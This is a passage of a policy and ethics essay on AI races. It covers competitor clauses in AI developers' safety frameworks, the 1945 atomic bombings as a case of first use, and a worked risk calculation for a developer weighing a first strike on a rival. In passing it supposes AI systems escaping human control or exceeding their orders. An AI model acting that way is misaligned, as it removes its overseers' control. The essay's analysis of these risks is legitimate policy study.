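An extreme case shows why information can be dangerous. Suppose the state with the better performance always wins, losing safely is as bad as a disaster (*η* = 1), and both states know each other's capabilities. The state that is behind has nothing to lose, so it drops its safety to zero. The leader can then stay in front only if its safety level is no higher than its lead in capability. A lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance.

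Learning that a rival's capabilities are far from its own reduces the pressure on a state to cut corners, while learning that they are close makes both sides cut more. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless decisiveness is high, so in most races the world is safer if capabilities are public than if each state knows only its own. They also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness contributes more to the risk, because safety then becomes a public good that each state is tempted to leave to the other.

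They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search widely for something that works. AI developers do a good deal of both, so it isn't clear which case applies. The leading American companies also seem close together in cyber capability, and publishing the facts could do the most harm when competitors are close. However, the model leaves out negotiation. Two governments that discover they are nearly level could agree to slow down together instead of each cutting corners.

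The model shows that the replaceability argument can be circular. If two developers learn that they are close, each can say that the other would go ahead anyway. Both may be right, but each is right only because the other reasons the same way.

### Rival clauses in developers' policies

AI companies have written versions of this argument into their safety policies, usually in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Measuring marginal risk is often sensible because a model's total risk is very hard to estimate. The dispute is about using competitors' models as the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research group GovAI, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks did this, openly or by implication. The practice is unusual in other industries. They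 point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has had more passenger deaths.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced a much broader clause that did not require the other developer to be malicious. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its models would add only a small amount of risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

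Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one paused while the others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

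The new policy commits Anthropic to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. If Anthropic has a significant lead, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument of its own, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

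Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when someone could say that others would do it anyway. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. But that leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement at the time. The commitments also cover only "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. A model that was dangerous only because it was good at hacking wouldn't trigger either commitment.

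Anthropic also had another reason for the rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This concern is reasonable, and the new policy's regular risk reports may partly address it. Critics were more troubled by the change in what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the rewrite, notes that earlier versions always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change, and that Anthropic could have stated the condition from the start. Both points seem right, since Anthropic had reserved the option to revise the policy,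 but outsiders had good reason to read it as a promise to stop.

OpenAI had no such clause in 2023 but added one in April 2025, with more conditions than Anthropic's. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

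Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, didn't mention competitors either. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a milder version, under which it may accept weaker security for a model whose capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. It also wrote that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them. That is probably true of securing a model against theft, since a thief can steal a similar model from the least secure developer.

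Meta's 2025 framework went furthest, rating a model "critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe wouldn't happen without that model. This test has a serious flaw, because if two companies each release a model that could help a terrorist build the same weapon, neither is unique, so neither is rated critical, however dangerous both are.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* mostly fixes this. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, and "uniquely enable" remains in only one part of the critical threshold. Meta also changed the baseline, so the framework covers only catastrophic outcomes that nobody could currently bring about with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. Because the baseline excludes general-purpose AI, a competitor's model can't remove a danger from the framework's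 scope.

### Checking the claim about a rival

To illustrate the developers' argument, suppose an open-weight model gives good answers to a certain kind of hacking question. If another company blocks the same questions on its own model, it stops few attackers but hinders defenders who rely on that model. The company might do more good by putting the effort into detecting attacks. Williams and colleagues accept that this reasoning is intuitively sensible, but they object that a company has to get three difficult judgements right before it applies, and the policies don't explain how any company would do so.

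A company first has to show that its competitor's model is dangerous enough. Judging this is hard even for its own models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A competitor may also leave details out of its announcements, or exaggerate to impress customers. AISI's tests have since made the comparison somewhat easier, at least for cyber capability.

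AISI's range results help much less in judging whether the competitor's safeguards really are weaker, because AISI ran models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders may not be able to detect others by watching how a model behaves. Two different methods can also protect equally well.

Mistakes at this stage can compound. Suppose two companies have equally strong safeguards, but each thinks the other's are 80 percent as strong as they really are and cuts its own to just above that level. If both then make the same mistake again, their safeguards fall to about 64 percent of their original strength, even though neither company's were ever weaker than the other's. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI would be relying on the same mistaken estimate. Its promise to share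 information might prevent it, if the other company shared information too.

Finally, the company has to show that lowering its safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions:

- *Attackers know about the less protected model.* They may not, and may use a famous model instead.
- *They can switch to it easily.* An open-weight model can be free to download but hard to run without expensive chips and technical skill.
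- *Combining the two models gives them no extra advantage.* It often would. One model might be better at finding flaws, for example, and the other at writing the code to exploit them.

The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional people. Likewise, a second AI system that might escape human control adds to the risk from the first. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 percent, and it could be higher if the systems helped each other.

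Even a company that made all three judgements correctly could contribute to a gradual decline. If ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5 percent, it ends up 63 percent higher, though each company could truthfully call its own increase small. This is the problem of Glover's bandits, and courts have faced it too. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. In some legal systems all five are liable, because otherwise nobody would be.

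The argument for lowering safeguards is therefore strongest when the less protected model is already public, the danger is deliberate misuse, and attackers are known to use that model. It is much weaker when a competitor is only "on track" to reach a threshold, as in Anthropic's 2024 clause. The company must then forecast its competitor's progress, much as American intelligence tried to forecast Soviet missile numbers and got them wrong. The company would also save money if it predicted that the competitor would reach the threshold.

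### From safeguards to attacks

These clauses are about how well a company protects its own models, so they do little to justify using a dangerous capability on someone else. A filter may be pointless once an unfiltered model is available, but an attack on a power grid does damage even if many other people could have carried it out.

The replaceability argument could support an attack in one kind of case, where the attack takes the place of a worse one that would hit the same target just as soon. Suppose a criminal group is about to wipe a hospital's records from a stolen server, and a developer can shut the server down for an hour while the hospital recovers them. Preventing a greater harm is then a better defence than "someone else would have done it", and the necessity test already covers it.

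Good evidence that someone else will exploit a flaw is usually a reason to get it fixed. A developer that knows a rival would exploit a particular flaw must know about the flaw too, so it can tell the people who are able to fix it. The risk that disclosure will help attackers also matters less if they would soon find the flaw themselves. A developer that is confident enough of a rival's plans to strike first should therefore explain why it didn't warn the target instead.

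## The decision to use the atomic bomb in 1945

In 1945, American officials chose not to warn Japan before attacking it with a weapon that nobody had ever used. The atomic bombings are the best-documented case of first use, so they are a good test of whether the criteria lead to an answer when most of the evidence is public. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects the main American and Japanese documents, but historians who have read them still disagree about whether the bombings were necessary.

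### From May to August 1945

Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945 and learned the full scale of the bomb project on 25 April. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in his briefing that the target "was always expected to be Japan". By May a committee of officers and scientists was choosing target cities. It looked for urban areas more than three miles across. Hiroshima also suited the committee because American bombers had spared the city, so the new weapon's effect would be obvious.

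Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, chaired the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists who advised on the bomb. On 31 May the committee agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by workers' houses. It also recommended attacking without warning.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory heard about these conclusions on 2 June, which set off a "flurry of activity", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Nine days later, in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) opposed a surprise attack and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before Allied representatives. They argued that if countries could agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. If countries couldn't agree, they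 thought an arms race would begin in earnest by the morning after the bomb was first revealed, so the United States should keep it hidden while extending its lead.

The second argument counts against a demonstration as much as against an attack. It was also weaker than the scientists knew, because spies had already told the Soviet government about the project.

On 16 June, Robert Oppenheimer and the three other physicists on the Interim Committee's scientific panel answered that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" (Famous Trials, *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons*, 1945). They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. But whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender was mostly a political question, and their answer to it did a lot to end the discussion.

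Szilard, who had helped start the project, tried once more. On 17 July, the day after the first successful test of an atomic bomb, he and about 70 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use it until Japan had refused detailed, public surrender terms. Truman never saw the petition. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that it went through James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, who opposed it. The surviving letters suggest instead that Szilard sent it through army channels, and that Groves held it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office, which filed it.

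On 25 July the US Army ordered its air force to drop the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki, and to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. The next day the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" but didn't mention a new weapon. Japan's prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, said his government would ignore it.

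An American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Manchuria just after midnight on 9 August, and a second atomic bomb hit Nagasaki later that morning. On 10 August Japan offered to surrender if Emperor Hirohito kept his powers as sovereign. The United States replied without accepting or rejecting this condition, and on 14 August Hirohito told his government to accept the American reply.

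### Whether Truman decided

Truman did little to direct any of this. The historian Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) describes a new book in which Wellerstein goes further and questions whether Truman understood what he was approving. Truman's one real intervention was to agree with Stimson to take Kyoto, the old capital, off the target list. Stimson had exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and Wellerstein thinks Truman came away believing that Hiroshima was a purely military target.

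The bombing of Nagasaki seems to have surprised Truman. The next day he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission, and he spoke of the horror of killing so many people. But National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) describes a British telegram reporting that Truman was considering a third atomic attack hours before he heard that Japan had surrendered.

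Other historians, including Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, think that Truman made a real choice among several kinds of diplomacy and warfare. If Wellerstein is right, though, Truman had the authority to judge whether the attack was proportionate but didn't know who lived at the target.

### The alternatives

Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings* that officials had several options besides the bombings and an invasion of Japan, and that they discussed most of them. People who defend the bombings usually compare them with an invasion.

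Over lunch on 31 May, the Interim Committee briefly discussed a demonstration of the bomb, before the scientific panel took up the question. People who were there recalled worrying that the bomb might fail, or that Japan might move American prisoners into the area. Another objection was that the United States had only two bombs ready in early August. A failed demonstration would have delayed the weapon's use by weeks but not prevented it, because the United States expected a third bomb later in August and three or four more in September, and the invasion wasn't due until November.

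A demonstration of the bomb probably would have failed. Even after Hiroshima, the Japanese army wanted to delay any decision until it had investigated the attack. An explosion in a desert was unlikely to persuade generals who weren't persuaded by the loss of a city.

An explicit warning would have been simpler. In late May, George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested using the bomb first on a military target such as a naval base, and then on industrial areas after telling the people there to leave. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, asked for a preliminary warning in a memo of 27 June. The Interim Committee preferred surprise because it wanted the greatest possible psychological effect. The Potsdam Declaration did warn Japan of destruction, but Ord objects that Japan couldn't make an informed decision without being told that the bomb existed. One more sentence in the declaration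 could have disclosed this without causing any delay, though it might have achieved nothing.

The alternative with the most support inside the government was to promise that Japan could keep its emperor. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Japan, urged Truman to do this in June, and Stimson also favoured it. The draft declaration that reached Truman included such a promise, but Byrnes had the promise removed. Opponents feared a bad reaction from the American public. George Lincoln, an army planner, thought any wording that invited negotiation might prolong the war or lead to a compromise peace.

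American codebreakers had good evidence of how Japan would respond to a promise that the imperial house would survive. In July they read a message in which Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, advised his government to surrender on that single condition. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, refused. This suggests that the promise wouldn't have been enough at that point, although Togo may have felt unable to sound conciliatory in an official cable. Wellerstein replies that adding the promise would have been easy and wouldn't have affected the later timetable. He seems right about the timetable, but a concession could also have encouraged Japanese leaders who hoped to win better terms by fighting on.

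Ord goes further and argues that the demand for unconditional surrender existed only because Roosevelt misspoke in a broadcast in January 1943. Roosevelt did later say that the phrase had just popped into his head, but earlier records show that the demand was deliberate, whether or not it was a mistake. A State Department committee had recommended unconditional surrender in 1942, Roosevelt told his military chiefs on 7 January 1943 that he would support it, and Churchill cabled his cabinet about it four days before Roosevelt announced it at a press conference.

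The United States could also have waited for the Soviet Union to enter the war against Japan. Stalin told Truman in July that he would attack around 15 August, so waiting would have delayed the bombing of Hiroshima by about nine days. Truman wrote in his diary that a Soviet attack would finish the Japanese, though Marshall was less sure. By late July, Byrnes and perhaps Truman hoped that the war would end before Soviet troops could claim much territory. Stalin attacked sooner than he had planned because Hiroshima made him fear that the war would end without him.

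Navy and air force leaders had hoped that blockade and conventional bombing would force Japan to surrender. Army planners expected this to take too long, and Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* notes that Japan hadn't surrendered after a March raid on Tokyo killed 90,000 people. Planning for a 1 November invasion of the southern island of Kyushu therefore continued until the war ended. But in early August, intelligence reports of a huge Japanese build-up there were making planners reconsider. Rauchway's *Oppenheimer omnibus* concludes that the probable alternative to the atomic bombs was more firebombing, not an invasion.

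### Casualty estimates

Stimson gave the best-known justification for the bombings in Harper's Magazine in February 1947. He wrote that officials had told him to expect more than a million American casualties from an invasion. Casualties include wounded and missing soldiers as well as dead ones. The estimates made in the summer of 1945 varied widely:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
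|---|---|---|
| Joint War Plans Committee, 15 June 1945 | US casualties in southern Kyushu and then the Tokyo area | 193,500, including 40,000 dead |
| Marshall, 18 June 1945 | US casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu | About 31,000 at most |
| Admiral Leahy, 18 June 1945 | The Okinawa casualty rate of 35 percent, applied to about 767,000 troops | About 268,000 |
| Former president Herbert Hoover, May 1945 | American lives that an early peace might save | 500,000 to 1 million |
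| William Shockley, War Department consultant, July 1945 | Total US casualties in the conquest of Japan | 1.7 to 4 million, including 400,000 to 800,000 dead |
| Stimson, February 1947 | US casualties | More than 1 million |

Lincoln dismissed Hoover's figure as far too high, and it isn't clear that Shockley's figure reached any decision-maker. Stimson's number is therefore at the high end of what officials had heard, and he had a reason to choose a high one. Bunk's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb* describes Stimson's article as a reply to the scientists, journalists and clergy who had attacked the bombings in 1946. Groves had supplied drafts of the article, according to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data.

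The June planners had assumed about 350,000 Japanese troops on Kyushu, but by early August American intelligence had found well over half a million, so their casualty estimate was probably too low. About a fifth of the casualties in that estimate were deaths. If the same proportion applied to Stimson's figure of a million casualties, about 200,000 Americans would have died.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020) finds that credible estimates of deaths from the two bombs cluster around 110,000 and 210,000. The lower total comes from studies in the 1940s, which put the dead at about 70,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. The higher total comes from a 1977 re-estimate of about 140,000 in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki. The rubble and the disruption of wartime Japan make a precise count impossible.

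An invasion would very probably have killed more people than the bombs did, even on the June estimate, once Japanese deaths are included. On Okinawa, far more Japanese soldiers and civilians died than Americans. Comparing the bombs with other alternatives is harder because the war was killing people everywhere Japan still occupied. The historian Robert Newman estimated in 1995 that it was killing more than 250,000 people a month, most of them Asian civilians. On his figure, a two-week delay for a demonstration that failed would have led to about 125,000 more deaths, which is above the lower estimate for both bombs. His figure is rough. American officials hardly discussed these deaths, so they can't have been the reason for the attack, but they are still a reason not to treat waiting as harmless.

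This consideration doesn't apply to alternatives that would have taken no extra time. The Allies could have included both a promise about the emperor and a warning about the new weapon in a declaration they were issuing anyway.

### Why historians still disagree about necessity

The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of what bombing had achieved, reported in July 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan to invade. Newman and Bernstein each compared this claim with the survey's own interviews of Japanese leaders and found that the interviews supported it much less than the survey suggested. The survey also had a stake in this conclusion, which strengthened the case for conventional air power when the air force wanted to become a separate service.

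Even if the survey was right, the atomic bombings were unnecessary only if waiting would have done less harm. By Newman's figure, almost three more months of war would have killed roughly 700,000 people. Critics of the bombings therefore have a better case if they rely on an alternative that could have ended the war in August.

The historian Richard Frank, who makes perhaps the strongest case that Japan wasn't about to surrender, relies mainly on the intercepted messages. He cites Togo's refusal of Sato's advice and Tokyo's failure to settle on any peace terms by 2 August. He also cites an Allied assessment that the Japanese army would want terms that let it rise again, which no Allied government could have accepted. He adds that blockade and attacks on Japan's railways would have caused mass starvation. This is strong evidence against the claim that the United States ignored a Japanese attempt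 to surrender in July. It is less useful for judging what a warning, a promise about the emperor and a Soviet attack might have achieved together.

Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who used Soviet, Japanese and American sources, argues that the Soviet invasion did more than the bombs to end the war. Japan's leaders had been counting on Moscow to arrange a peace, and they kept seeking its help after Hiroshima until the invasion ended that hope. Frank calls the invasion "significant but not decisive", and Sadao Asada emphasises the shock of the bombs.

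The Japanese records give some support to each side. Hirohito told Togo on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that ending the war quickly was now the top priority. But the cabinet hadn't agreed. Even after both bombs and the invasion, the army minister and the two chiefs of staff wanted four conditions for surrender, including no occupation. The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, thought the bomb and the Soviet attack had together made surrender easier. Because the Hiroshima bombing and the Soviet attack came three days apart, documents are unlikely to show what either would have done alone.

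Alperovitz argues that American leaders knew they could end the war by combining a promise about the emperor with a Soviet attack, and used the bomb largely to impress the Soviet Union. He relies on Truman's diary and on Stimson's, in which the bomb appears as the "master card" in American diplomacy. The diaries show convincingly that officials thought about the bomb's effect on Moscow, but not that they were confident of ending the war without it. In June, Lincoln called the end of the war "unpredictable" and speculated that it might take both Soviet entry and a landing, or the threat of one. A bad motive also wouldn't show that the bombing was unnecessary, since leaders can welcome the other effects of an attack that is necessary.

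Bernstein agrees that intimidating the Soviet Union was a welcome bonus, but thinks the main aim was to end the war quickly. In his account, officials never saw avoiding the bomb as a goal, so they didn't weigh the alternatives and reject them. They regarded it as a legitimate weapon, and after the raid on Tokyo, killing a city's inhabitants no longer seemed to need special justification. He also doubts that any major power with the bomb would have held back in 1945, according to *Learning from Truman's Decision*. That may well be true, but it explains the decision without justifying it.

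If Bernstein is right, the United States did not properly apply the necessity test, whatever the result would have been. Hiroshima might still have been necessary, given what Frank shows about Japan's leaders. Nagasaki is much harder to defend. The air force moved that mission forward from 11 August to 9 August because it expected bad weather, so Japan had only three days to confirm what had destroyed Hiroshima and decide how to respond. The historian Robert Maddox argues that a second bomb stopped Japanese hardliners from explaining the first one away. But a second bomb would have done this just as well a week later, if it had still been needed.

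### Anscombe's objection

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought this argument missed the point. In 1956 she opposed Oxford University's plan to give Truman an honorary degree, and explained why in a pamphlet, *Mr Truman's Degree*. She accepted that, in the circumstances, the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives. But she argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is murder, however good the end. She also pointed out that those circumstances included the Allies' insistence on unconditional surrender.

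Her objection depends on whether the deaths were a means or a side effect, since she accepted that a lawful attack may kill some civilians by accident. The Interim Committee seems to have wanted both a military target and a psychological shock. It chose a war plant surrounded by houses to have the greatest psychological effect, and the planners wanted a large city. The shock depended on destroying the city, so the deaths were hardly a side effect. Walzer's exception for supreme emergencies wouldn't justify the bombing either, because Japan was already losing.

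The best reply to Anscombe is that other innocent people would have died if the war had continued, including many in China and Southeast Asia who had no more say in it than the people of Hiroshima. Her rule against deliberately killing the innocent would require her to accept those deaths, even if they were far more numerous. People who find this intolerable will reject the rule, and more evidence about 1945 won't change their minds. But Stimson and Marshall also had doubts about deliberately killing civilians, and Bernstein describes them as caught between an older morality and total war.

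### Teller's argument

In early July 1945, the physicist Edward Teller suggested to Szilard that using the bomb might make nuclear war less likely, because people would see how terrible it was. The scientific panel had also thought that military use might improve the prospects for peace. Most of the atomic scientists expected the opposite, since an attack would set a precedent. Ord thinks both effects were probably real and doesn't know which was stronger.

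The evidence since then is mixed. The nuclear taboo that Tannenwald describes fits Teller's prediction, and Truman's horror at the bombings seems to have made him keep later bombs under his own control. But Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet bomb project within two weeks of Hiroshima. Franck and his colleagues had predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in four. A demonstration could also have had both effects, although films of a ruined island would surely have frightened people less than reports from Hiroshima did.

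Teller's argument is dangerous to rely on because it treats the harm as a benefit. By its logic, an attack teaches a better lesson the more people it kills. It also assumes that everyone will learn to avoid the weapon, but some may decide they need one.

### Comparing the bomb with AI

Martin and Halina warn in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the comparison misleads people about AI. Four of their five differences concern how hard the technology is to build. The Manhattan Project had settled science, a clear technical goal, an unusual concentration of experts and unprecedented money. The difference in funding is out of date, since several technology companies now each spend more in a year than the project cost, which was roughly $30 billion in today's money. None of these four differences has much bearing on whether to use a capability once it exists.

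The scientists anticipated many of the bomb's political effects but had little influence on its use. A developer's safety researchers could be in the same position, writing a careful report that has little effect on whether the developer uses the capability.

The pressure to get something for the money could also recur with AI. Byrnes told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had bought for two billion dollars. Franck and his colleagues countered that the United States had large stocks of poison gas it didn't use, and that the public seemed to accept keeping a weapon only for an extreme emergency. A company whose investors expect a return may find it harder to explain why it isn't using a capability it paid to develop.

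Martin and Halina's fifth difference is the urgency that fear of Nazi Germany gave the project, and it points to the biggest problem with the analogy. By August 1945 Germany had surrendered, but the United States was still fighting Japan, and more people died with each week of delay. This is the best argument for using the bomb quickly, but a developer at peace can't make it, because its rival may never attack anyone. If the bombings are hard to justify even during a world war, a strike on a rival's data centre needs better evidence of necessity than Truman had.

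The bomb also had no defensive use. The Franck Report warned that science could offer no effective protection against it, so the choice was between using it, demonstrating it and keeping it secret. A developer with a cyber-capable model can repair the software flaws the model finds. However, the United States had a four-year monopoly, while an AI developer's lead may last only months. A lead that short would leave less time for diplomacy, but would also make any advantage from striking first less durable.

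The option of a demonstration is the point on which the comparison with 1945 gives the least support to an AI developer that wants to strike. The officials of 1945 had few bombs, feared a dud and expected much of the bomb's effect to come from surprise. A developer can cheaply show a sceptical government what its model does to a simulated network, and can repeat the test if it fails, without hurting anybody. A simulation can't prove that an attack on a well-defended rival would succeed, but a warning may only need to show that the danger is worth discussing.

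## Weighing the options when probabilities are uncertain

A developer considering a first strike doesn't know whether its rival would cause a catastrophe, or whether the strike itself would. It can still work out what each risk would have to be for a strike to make sense. The following example shows how, using invented round numbers that aren't estimates of any real risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if no one intervenes. The developer has three options. It can do nothing. It can use its capability first, which removes 60 percent of the rival's risk but adds a 3 percent risk of catastrophe, perhaps because the strike starts a war or the AI exceeds its orders. Or it can take the best alternative found through the necessity procedure, such as a warning combined with repairs, which removes 40 percent of the rival's risk and adds none.

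| Option | Risk left from the rival | Risk added | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| First use | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Best alternative | 6% | 0% | 6% |

First use is better than doing nothing, but it is still the wrong choice because another option leaves less risk. A developer that compares first use only with inaction will miss this, much as people who compare bombing Hiroshima only with invading Japan miss the other options available in 1945.

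The answer depends on how dangerous the rival is. Let *q* be the rival's risk, *a* the share of it that first use removes, *b* the share that the alternative removes, and *r* the risk that first use adds. The total risks are then:

- doing nothing: *q*
- first use: (1 − *a*)*q* + *r*
- the alternative: (1 − *b*)*q*

First use beats doing nothing when *aq* > *r*, so *q* has to be above *r*/*a*, which is 3% / 0.6 = 5%. It beats the alternative only when (*a* − *b*)*q* > *r*, so *q* has to be above *r*/(*a* − *b*), which is 3% / 0.2 = 15%.

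The second threshold depends heavily on how well the strike works. If first use removed 50 percent of the rival's risk instead of 60, *q* would have to be above 30 percent. If it removed only 40 percent, no value of *q* would be high enough. The added risk matters too. At *q* = 10%, the strike beats the alternative only if *r* is below 2 percent. The developer also has to estimate *q*, and people with access to secret intelligence have got such estimates badly wrong.

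This simplified example treats every catastrophe as equally bad and ignores smaller harms, including any deaths from a strike that goes exactly to plan. It assumes that the rival's risk stays the same regardless of what the developer is seen to be preparing. Adding the two risks of first use also double-counts cases in which both catastrophes happen. This makes little difference if the risks are independent, since the correct total is then 6.88 percent.

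A more important simplification is the assumption that the developer can choose only one option. If a strike would remove 60 percent of whatever risk the alternative left, doing both would leave 2.4 percent from the rival plus the added 3 percent, for a total of 5.4 percent. This is slightly better than the 6 percent left by the alternative alone. That is a fair point in favor of first use, but some alternatives stop working once an attack begins, since a rival is unlikely to keep negotiating with a developer that has just destroyed its servers. A developer that tries the alternative first may also find that it has worked and that there is no reason to strike.

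### The value of waiting

At *q* = 20%, the total risk is 11 percent with first use and 12 percent with the alternative, so a developer that has to choose at once should use the capability first. But a 20 percent risk can reflect uncertainty about what kind of rival the developer faces. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 40 percent risk, and the developer can find out which before it acts.

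If the rival turns out to be harmless, the developer does nothing and the risk is zero. If the rival is dangerous, the developer strikes and the risk is 19 percent, with 16 points from the rival and 3 from the strike. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average risk is 9.5 percent, which is 1.5 points lower than the 11 percent from striking at once. Waiting helps only because it avoids the strike's 3 percent risk in the half of cases where the rival is harmless. Delay therefore lowers the total risk if the delay itself adds less than 1.5 points.

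Delay can add risk because the rival may deploy its system before the developer has finished investigating. If a dangerous rival deploys first, the risk is 40 percent instead of 19 percent. Since the rival is dangerous only half the time, each 10 percent chance that it deploys first adds about one percentage point to the overall risk. The developer should therefore wait unless there is more than about a 14 percent chance that a dangerous rival will deploy in the meantime.

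Real investigations don't give perfect answers. If the developer's evidence is right 80 percent of the time, the rival's risk is 32 percent after a worrying result and 8 percent after a reassuring one. The developer does best to strike in the first case, which leaves a 15.8 percent risk, and to take the alternative in the second, which leaves 4.8 percent. The average is 10.3 percent, so waiting now lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points, about half as much as before. A developer shouldn't delay a decision for evidence that is unlikely to change it.

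*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar result in the theory of investment, where waiting is more valuable when a mistake would be worse. In a race, though, the fear that a rival will win makes delay seem more dangerous. If the fear is exaggerated, it can lead a developer to strike when a few more days of investigation would have shown that it didn't need to.

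### Expected value, worst cases and precaution

The calculations so far use the expected-value rule, which weights each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the least expected harm. Under this rule, the alternative is better at *q* = 10%, and first use is better at *q* = 20% if the developer can't wait. The rule's weakness is that the better option changes between 14 and 16 percent, and nobody can estimate a rival's intentions that precisely.

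A developer still needs probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to work with rough estimates whenever doing nothing is just one option among others. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. A developer that refuses to estimate *q* still has to choose whether to act, and that choice will make sense only for some values of *q*.

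Another common objection is Pascal's mugging. If the claimed harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else, so anyone with a frightening enough story can win the argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The worked example also avoids the problem because the rival and the strike risk the same catastrophe, so its size cancels out and the thresholds stay at 5 and 15 percent however terrible it is. But if the worst result of a strike were only a hundredth as bad as what the rival might do, the 15 percent threshold would fall to 0.15 percent. Developers who fear extinction can come to see a war as acceptable through this reasoning.

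Under a worst-case rule, a developer ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't help in the example, because all three options could end in the same catastrophe. It works better when only one option risks the worst outcome. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled hearing in 1942 that an atomic explosion might set off a reaction that would destroy life on Earth. He thought accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

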